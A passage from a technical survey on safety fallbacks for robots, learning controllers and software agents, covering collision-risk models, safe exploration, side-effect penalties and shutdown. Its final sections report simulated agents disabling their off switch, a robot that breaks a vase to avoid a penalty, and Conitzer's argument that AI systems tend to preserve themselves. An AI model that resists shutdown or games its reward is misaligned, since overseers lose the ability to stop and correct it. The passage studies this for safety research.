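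$$P(s) = \min_{\phi \in \Phi}\ P(\text{collision} \mid s, \phi)$$

One group, Bautin, Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard, published *Inevitable Collision States: A Probabilistic Perspective*. The other, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, proved in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the new definition agrees with the old one when the robot knows exactly how everything will move. Each manoeuvre then has a collision probability of 0 or 1, so the minimum is 1 only if every manoeuvre ends in a collision. Testing a short list of manoeuvres still errs on the side of caution, because leaving some out can't lower the minimum.

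Bautin and colleagues treat this number as the probability that the state is an ICS, but it can be higher than that. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step left or right with equal probability, and the robot can swerve either way. Each swerve has a 50 per cent chance of hitting him, so the number is 50 per cent. But whichever way he steps, one of the swerves will avoid him, so the state is not an ICS. The number is the risk for a robot that commits to one manoeuvre now. If the robot can wait until the pedestrian has moved, it can avoid him every time. Daniel Althoff's later thesis, *Safety Assessment for Motion Planning in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments* (2013), includes a method that accounts for such changes of route.

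### How the probability is computed

Bautin and colleagues assume that the robot already has a probability map for each obstacle at each future moment. Their first program works backwards from the obstacles and takes a lot of computation because it calculates the risk for many states the robot may never reach. Their second starts from the robot's own state and follows only the manoeuvres on its list. They recommend the second program as the effective one.

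Althoff and colleagues predict each person's position as a bell-shaped distribution. They lay a grid over the floor, mark the cells that the robot would cover while braking, and add up the probabilities that the person is in each marked cell. When several people are present, the method counts only the most dangerous person in each time interval. Three people who each pose a 10 per cent risk in the same interval are therefore counted as a 10 per cent risk, although their combined risk is 27 per cent if they move independently.

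The definition also multiplies the chances of getting through successive intervals, which can cause the opposite error of overestimating the risk. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone is standing in the robot's way for five intervals, the formula gives a collision risk of 67 per cent instead of 20. Althoff deals with both problems in the thesis by combining the risks from all the people, and by simulating many complete movements for each person and counting how many end in a collision.

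The thesis also extends the calculation beyond the end of a plan. If a plan has a collision risk of $P_1$ and the state where it ends has a risk of $P_2$, the total is

$$1 - (1 - P_1)(1 - P_2)$$

If a plan has a 1 per cent risk and ends in a state with a 20 per cent risk, its total risk is about 21 per cent. A plan with a 4 per cent risk and an end state with a 2 per cent risk has a total of about 6 per cent. A robot that ignored the risk of the end states would choose the first plan, even though its total risk is higher.

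### Everywhere or nowhere

In 2014 Fraichard argued against relying on probabilities, although he had helped to introduce them here. He objected that they can never give a strict guarantee and only let a robot minimise its risk. He doubts that people will ever happily trust their lives to a car on that basis.

He also points out the paradox that a person is eventually everywhere in a conservative model but, in effect, nowhere in a probabilistic one, because the person's probability spreads more and more thinly. Neither prediction helps a robot decide where to go.

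The second half of the paradox comes from looking at one moment at a time. Suppose someone wanders blindly around a round hall with a radius of 20 metres, and touches a parked robot if their centres come within half a metre. Once the person is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of contact at any moment is a negligible 0.06 per cent. But at 1 metre per second, the person sweeps over 1 of the hall's 1,257 square metres every second. By the gas calculation used earlier for satellites, the chance of at least one contact within ten minutes is about 38 per cent. A program that stops predicting once the distributions are uniform, as Bautin and colleagues propose, leaves out the risk that keeps accumulating after that point.

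### A bound that someone can check

The best reply to Fraichard's objection is that "the chance of a collision is at most 1 per cent per trip" is a definite claim that tests can disprove. His own alternative, passive safety, is conditional too, because it fails if somebody moves faster than the assumed top speed. A probabilistic claim at least lets the designer account for how often that happens.

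Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, derive such a bound for machines subject to random disturbances. They measure danger by the time $\tau$ left before two machines would collide, and reserve a critical time $\tau_c$ for an emergency manoeuvre. The *barrier function*

$$B = e^{\tau_c - \tau}$$

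reaches 1 when only the reserved time is left. The controller may choose only commands that limit how fast $B$ is expected to grow. If $B$ starts at no more than $\gamma$, then, with the kind of settings used in their tests, the chance that it reaches 1 within a time $T$ is at most

$$\rho = 1 - (1 - \gamma)\,e^{-\beta T}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much growth the controller tolerates. With their values of 0.1 for $\gamma$ and 0.018 per second for $\beta$, the bound is 25 per cent for 10 seconds and 69 per cent for a minute. A bound quoted without a duration therefore says very little.

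The paper reports 1,000 simulations of two machines on crossing paths, in which only one could react, and only by changing its speed. The paper's controller avoided a collision in 91.8 per cent of the runs, above the guaranteed minimum of 75 per cent. A rival controller with the same nominal bound avoided a collision in only 62.4 per cent, so it can't always have met the theorem's condition. This supports the reply to Fraichard, because the test exposed a false guarantee.

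A backup manoeuvre improves the bound. If it succeeds with a probability of at least $p_B$ whenever the reserved time is reached, the bound becomes

$$(1 - p_B)\,\rho$$

With a backup that works nine times out of ten, a 25 per cent risk falls to 2.5 per cent. The designer has to estimate $p_B$ beforehand, for instance by simulation, and the backup manoeuvre must not endanger a third machine. The proof also seems to count only one use of the backup per pair of machines, although the system hands control back after a recovery and may need the backup again. A backup that works nine times out of ten has only a 35 per cent chance of working ten times in a row, so in a long mission the number of times the machine needs its backup can matter as much as the backup's reliability.

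### One in a million per second

Small risks also add up in ordinary operation. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision in each second, independently of the others, its chance of at least one collision in an hour is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3600} \approx 0.36\%$$

| Time in operation | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.36% |
| 8 hours | 2.8% |
| 40 hours | 13% |
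| 2,000 hours | 99.9% |

A fleet of 100 such robots would have a collision about every 2.8 hours.

The smaller the claimed risk, the more testing it takes to check. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below one in $n$, a tester needs about $3n$ trials without a failure. For a collision risk of one in a million per second, this takes about 830 hours without a collision. For one death in 10 million hours, the indicative limit mentioned earlier for automated vehicles, it takes about 30 million hours without a death. Nobody can drive that long before a launch, so claims about such rare events depend largely on the model.

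A limit on each plan is easier to enforce but harder to interpret. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) sets a 5 per cent limit on collision risk for a robot moving among pedestrians. The limit applies to the highest risk from any one pedestrian at any one moment. A plan with a 4 per cent risk of hitting each of four people would pass, although the risk of hitting at least one of them is about 15 per cent if they move independently. The robot also makes a new plan 20 times a second, so the limit is a poor guide to the risk of a whole trip.

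Planners with such limits tend to be too cautious, because the actual risk of their plans is usually far below the limit. Mustafa and colleagues therefore run three planners at once, with nominal limits of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. They estimate the actual risk of each plan and use the least cautious one whose estimated risk is below 5 per cent. If no plan qualifies, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

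### The frozen robot

In a dense crowd, a robot with this rule may spend much of its time standing still. Trautman and Krause named this the *freezing robot problem*. The robot judges every way forward too dangerous, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot, with a gap of 1.5 metres between them. The robot is 60 centimetres wide, so it fits through easily. But if the prediction allows each person to drift inwards at 20 centimetres per second, the predicted gap shrinks by 40 centimetres per second and is too narrow after 2.25 seconds. If the robot and the people are closing at 2 metres per second, the robot can't find a path between them when they are more than 4.5 metres away. A path reappears as they come closer, but in a crowd the same problem arises with the people behind them.

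Trautman and Krause argue that the robot's model has to include how people make room for each other, because that is how they get through a packed crowd. Better prediction of each person doesn't solve the problem, since there may be no gap until somebody makes one.

Althoff and colleagues simulated such cooperation with a robot moving at half a metre per second towards three people, who either ignored it or tried to avoid it with varying effort. In one scene, the collision probability fell from 40 to 18 per cent when the people reacted. They repeated the comparison in 100 random scenes for each of eight starting distances, and the largest average reduction was 48 per cent. These results show how much cooperation could matter under a distribution of effort that the researchers chose themselves, without measuring how people actually behave.

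Relying on cooperation is risky for people who can't offer it, such as a blind person or someone looking at a phone. A robot programmed to expect people to step aside may also drive closer to them, which reduces the safety gained. A designer can limit this by using cooperation only to decide where the robot should try to go, while still assuming that nobody will move out of the way when checking its braking. The robot would edge forward slowly and people would usually make room, but it could still stop in time if someone didn't.

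### Choosing the less harmful collision

Even when a collision is certain, some manoeuvres are much better than others. The car in the earlier example is 25 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and needs 28.6 metres to stop. If it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at 7 metres per second, with an eighth of the energy it would have had without braking. If it starts braking 0.3 seconds later, it hits at 11.6 metres per second, with 2.7 times as much energy as if it had braked at once. A controller that searches only for collision-free manoeuvres finds none here, so its designer has to specify what it does next.

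Althoff weights the probability of each collision by the energy that the two bodies absorb. For masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ that meet at a relative speed $v$ and don't bounce apart, this is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,v^2$$

The formula correctly treats a fast, heavy object as more dangerous than a slow, light one, but it can be badly wrong about harm to people. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car must hit either a stationary 15-tonne lorry or a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, at 5 metres per second in both cases. The energy is about 17,000 joules for the lorry and 900 for the pedestrian, so the formula favours hitting the pedestrian. But a crumple zone and seat belts protect the car's occupants and not the pedestrian. A planner that minimises harm therefore needs to estimate each person's injury, which depends on what part of the body is hit and what protects it.

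### When stopping keeps a person clamped

Factory robot arms work so close to people that some contact is unavoidable, for example when a worker suddenly reaches for a tool. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues divide this contact into two phases. The first impact is over too quickly for the controller to influence it, so the arm's speed, padding and effective mass determine the force. In the slower phase that follows, the arm may keep pushing, but the controller has time to respond. The paper attributes most real injuries, and especially deaths, to this second phase.

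The only standardised reaction is to stop. This works well if the person can move away, and the robot arm can later resume its path. But if the person's hand is between the arm and a table, the stopped arm keeps it clamped, so the fallback ends in a harmful state even though it worked as designed. If the stopped arm resists like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the person has to push with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, to move it 5 centimetres.

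One alternative is a *zero-gravity reflex*, in which the motors support only the arm's weight, so the worker can push it away. Another is to pull the arm back, though it may then hit something behind it. Reflexes can also be combined. For example, an arm holding an open container of hot coffee can let the worker push it in any direction while keeping the container upright.

The right reflex for a robot arm depends on what the arm is doing and holding, whether the person can move away, and what else is nearby. Vorndamme and colleagues classify situations by these features and measure how safe each reflex is in reference experiments. The robot may then use only reflexes that stay within the safety limits for the situation. They validate the procedure with ten reflexes in a task where a person and an arm pick and place objects together. For now, they reject letting a machine-learning system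 choose the reflex because it can't provide the guarantees that safety standards require.

Their method assumes one robot, one person and one unexpected contact at a time. It also assumes that the robot can detect whether the person is trapped, which they acknowledge current technology sometimes can't do. If an arm with nothing dangerous in its gripper can't detect this, yielding is probably the better default, since yielding needlessly usually only interrupts a task, while stopping when someone is trapped can crush a hand. An arm holding a blade should not drift freely, so its designer may have to prevent trapping in advance, for instance with a barrier that keeps hands out of the space between the arm and the table.

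## Learned controllers and software agents that cannot safely do nothing

A controller that learns by trial and error has to discover dangers that an engineer could work out in advance, such as where a robot arm might trap a hand. It also starts with no information about which of its actions can be undone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more reward. If the program crashes a simulated helicopter, it can restart the simulation, but crashing a real helicopter causes lasting damage.

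### Being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observes that most exploration methods assume a learner can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from every mistake. People are more careful. A novice flying a model helicopter at first keeps it low enough to land safely if shut off, and a sensible skier avoids valleys with no lift out.

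In Moldovan and Abbeel's version, somebody may recall the learner at a random time, and it must then be able to return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. The route home is its fallback. Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. They therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The learner may explore less than it safely could, but it meets the original requirement if its beliefs about its surroundings are sound.

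They also show that some simpler requirements fail. A list of forbidden places isn't enough, because the risk can depend on how often the learner visits a place. If each crossing of an icy patch has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a rover stuck, the rover has an 81 per cent chance of getting through four crossings and a 77 per cent chance of getting through five. If $\delta$ is 80 per cent, the fifth crossing breaks the requirement, although it is the same action in the same place as the first four.

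It is also not enough for a way back to exist, because the agent may not know which way it is. Suppose a rover can drop into a gully with two exits, one leading home and the other into deep sand, and doesn't know which is which. It has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing the exit that leads home.

Averaging over what the learner doesn't know is also misleading. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a slope is firm enough for a rover to climb. An averaged model treats each attempt as an independent 50 per cent chance, so it predicts a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. But the slope is either firm enough or it isn't, so if the first attempt fails, the rest will too, and the chance of success stays at 50 per cent.

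Their requirement also has a gap, because it averages over when the recall might come. If the recall has a 1 per cent chance of coming at each step, it has about an 80 per cent chance of coming within the first 161 steps. A plan that keeps a route home for 161 steps and then permanently gives it up therefore satisfies a $\delta$ of 80 per cent. A designer who needs a fallback at every moment has to impose the condition at every step.

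*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested the value of keeping a way back, using a simulated rover on a 120 by 70 metre map of Martian terrain with a crater and a hill. A version that avoided dangerous steps but didn't check for a way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The full method explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

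### Learning the way back

A learner often starts without a fallback. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that returns the robot to its starting condition. Before the robot acts, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. This is the Simplex arrangement, except that the program has to learn both the fallback and the monitor.

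In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and earned more reward. Both results came from simulations, and both systems still needed some manual resets. Early in training, the program has seen too few unrecoverable states to recognise them reliably, so it finds out by trying to reset several times and failing.

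### How far ahead a learner must look

A learner with a model of its surroundings can foresee some failures without experiencing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines a state as *irrecoverable* if it breaks no safety rule yet but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. This is the definition of an inevitable collision state (ICS) with violations in place of collisions.

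They assume that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, after the learner enters an irrecoverable state. The learner then pays a penalty $C$ at every step from the violation onwards. Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest rewards it can earn in one step, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. A safe one earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is always worth more if

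$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions per second.

| Case | $H^*$ | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation within 1 second | 10 steps | 0.11 |
| Car braking from 100 km/h | 35 steps | 0.42 |
| Violation within 100 seconds | 1,000 steps | 23,000 |
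| Robot reversing from a slightly faster object for five minutes | 3,000 steps | 12 trillion |

The assumption holds for a car among fixed obstacles, but it fails for the reversing robot if the object can start from any distance. The reason is the same one Fraichard gave against fixed horizons.

Looking further ahead also makes a learned model less reliable, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and errors can build up. To allow for these errors, Thomas and colleagues' proof uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states, which must include the true one, and the learner judges each action by the worst of them. Planning for the worst case made the learner too cautious to explore well, so the program they tested used the average prediction instead, and the proof doesn't cover it. With a ten-step horizon, the program trained four kinds of simulated robot with far fewer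 violations than methods without a model, and earned similar or better rewards. Derajić's learned safe sets, from 2026, avoid needing a long horizon by approximating the infinite-horizon answer in advance.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

A learner's way home can also be too much to ask for. If the home state includes everything in the room, a robot that breaks a vase can never return to it, and neither can one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the strict rule with a penalty, so that a robot can still make the omelette if the reward is high enough. At each step, the robot receives

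$$r - \beta\, d(s, s')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how much the present state $s$ differs from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes it isn't responsible for. In one test, a simulated robot took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have been irreversible.

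The obvious repair is to compare the world with an *inaction baseline*, the state it would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being turned off. The customer gets his sushi in this baseline, so the robot leaves it alone. But another simulated robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Because the vase was broken in the baseline, the robot incurred a penalty while the vase was intact. It collected the reward and then put the vase back so that it would break.

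A *stepwise* baseline prevents this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. To catch delayed effects, the program simulates what follows in both cases if the robot does nothing from then on. This baseline avoided both faults in the tests.

Measuring side effects against inaction still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. At 50 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car that stops steering drifts a metre off course in about a second. Suppose the controller spills the passenger's coffee. The program compares two futures in which nobody steers, one with the coffee spilled and one with the cup full. Both soon end in the same crash, so the controller receives almost no penalty for the spill.

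Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that works for every task. The machine's own fallback is a natural candidate. If the car brakes to a stop in its lane in both futures, the cup stays full in only one of them, so the spill is penalized. But the penalty then depends on the fallback being safe. If braking leaves the car on a railway crossing in front of a train, both futures again end in the same wreck and the spill is not penalized.

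*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests a definition of harm that also covers inaction. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and some other action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an uneventful drive is worth 0.9, a crash is worth 0.1, and the default is 0.9. A controller that does nothing on the bend causes harm, because steering would have prevented the crash. The definition's weakness is that somebody has to choose the default. If the designer sets it to 0.1, the value of the outcome when nobody steers, the crash no longer counts as harm. The paper calls the definition only a starting point.

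Ammann, one of their co-authors, has since returned to inaction as a baseline in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One example it gives of a safety specification is a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This is sensible for software that helps design clinical trials, one of the uses the thesis mentions, because people can design the trial without it. The comparison can be far too lenient for balancing a power grid, another of its examples. If the grid would certainly fail without a controller, one that causes a blackout one day in ten still looks like an improvement. The previous controller or a tested backup would be a more demanding baseline.

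### Shutdown as a fallback for AI systems

The usual fallback for software is to switch it off. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should carry a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by checking the system against a model of the world and a specification of what is acceptable. While the system runs, a monitor would look for signs that the model is wrong and could disable the system. But they warn that disabling a system can be unsafe, as it would be for the controller of a moving car. They want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

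For a self-driving car, the proposed backup has fewer rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings, which matters because it takes over when the main model may have failed. The proposal still depends on a safe state existing and the backup being able to reach it, which is the hardest part to establish for a car in traffic.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new check succeeds. A shorter period makes verification easier, but the effects of an action may continue after the period ends. Suppose a system approved for 60 minutes opens a valve after 50, and the tank it fills overflows 30 minutes later, when the system has been shut down for 20 minutes. A check that covers only the 60 minutes would miss the overflow. Under their definition, the world model must include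 all relevant future effects, so the verifier has to follow the water level after the shutdown too.

A machine may also resist being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues tested simulated agents that could disable their off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of future options, presumably because staying on gave them more options. They did not disable it when the penalty counted every change. But penalizing every change also discourages useful ones. On the winding road, with a wrecked car as the baseline, such a penalty would penalize a controller for preventing the crash.

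Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, argues that an AI system with almost any definite objective has a reason to preserve itself, because it can achieve little once it is off. He also considers how a system could do harm while pursuing its own shutdown. It might make major changes to the world so that its plan could not fail, or first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it really had shut down. In both cases the system ends up off, so a test that checks only whether it is running would count the shutdown as a success.

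*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows for this by letting the designer count only harmless shutdowns as safe. That is the right condition, but the designer still has to work out which shutdowns are harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) notes that its guarantee needs an extra assumption if the backup is an external kill switch. Wherever the switch would override the learner, the learner must have had another action that would not have triggered it. Otherwise, training cannot teach the learner to avoid triggering the switch.

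When a software agent changes files, accounts or servers, the order of its steps can determine whether shutting it down partway causes harm. Suppose an agent must replace the access key on 20 servers. If it cancels the old key first and somebody stops it after it installs the new one on 8 servers, the other 12 are locked out. If it installs the new key everywhere before cancelling the old one, and the servers accept both in the meantime, somebody can stop it at any point without locking out a server.

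Another remedy is the database *transaction*, which either completes a group of changes or undoes them all. It can't recall an email or payment that has already gone out, so an agent should leave such steps until everything they depend on has succeeded.

Neither remedy makes stopping safe if the agent is replacing the key because a thief has a copy. The thief has access until the agent cancels the old key, so stopping before then leaves every server exposed. The fallback has to finish the job. For example, a simpler program could read the agent's log, install the new key on the remaining servers and then cancel the old one.
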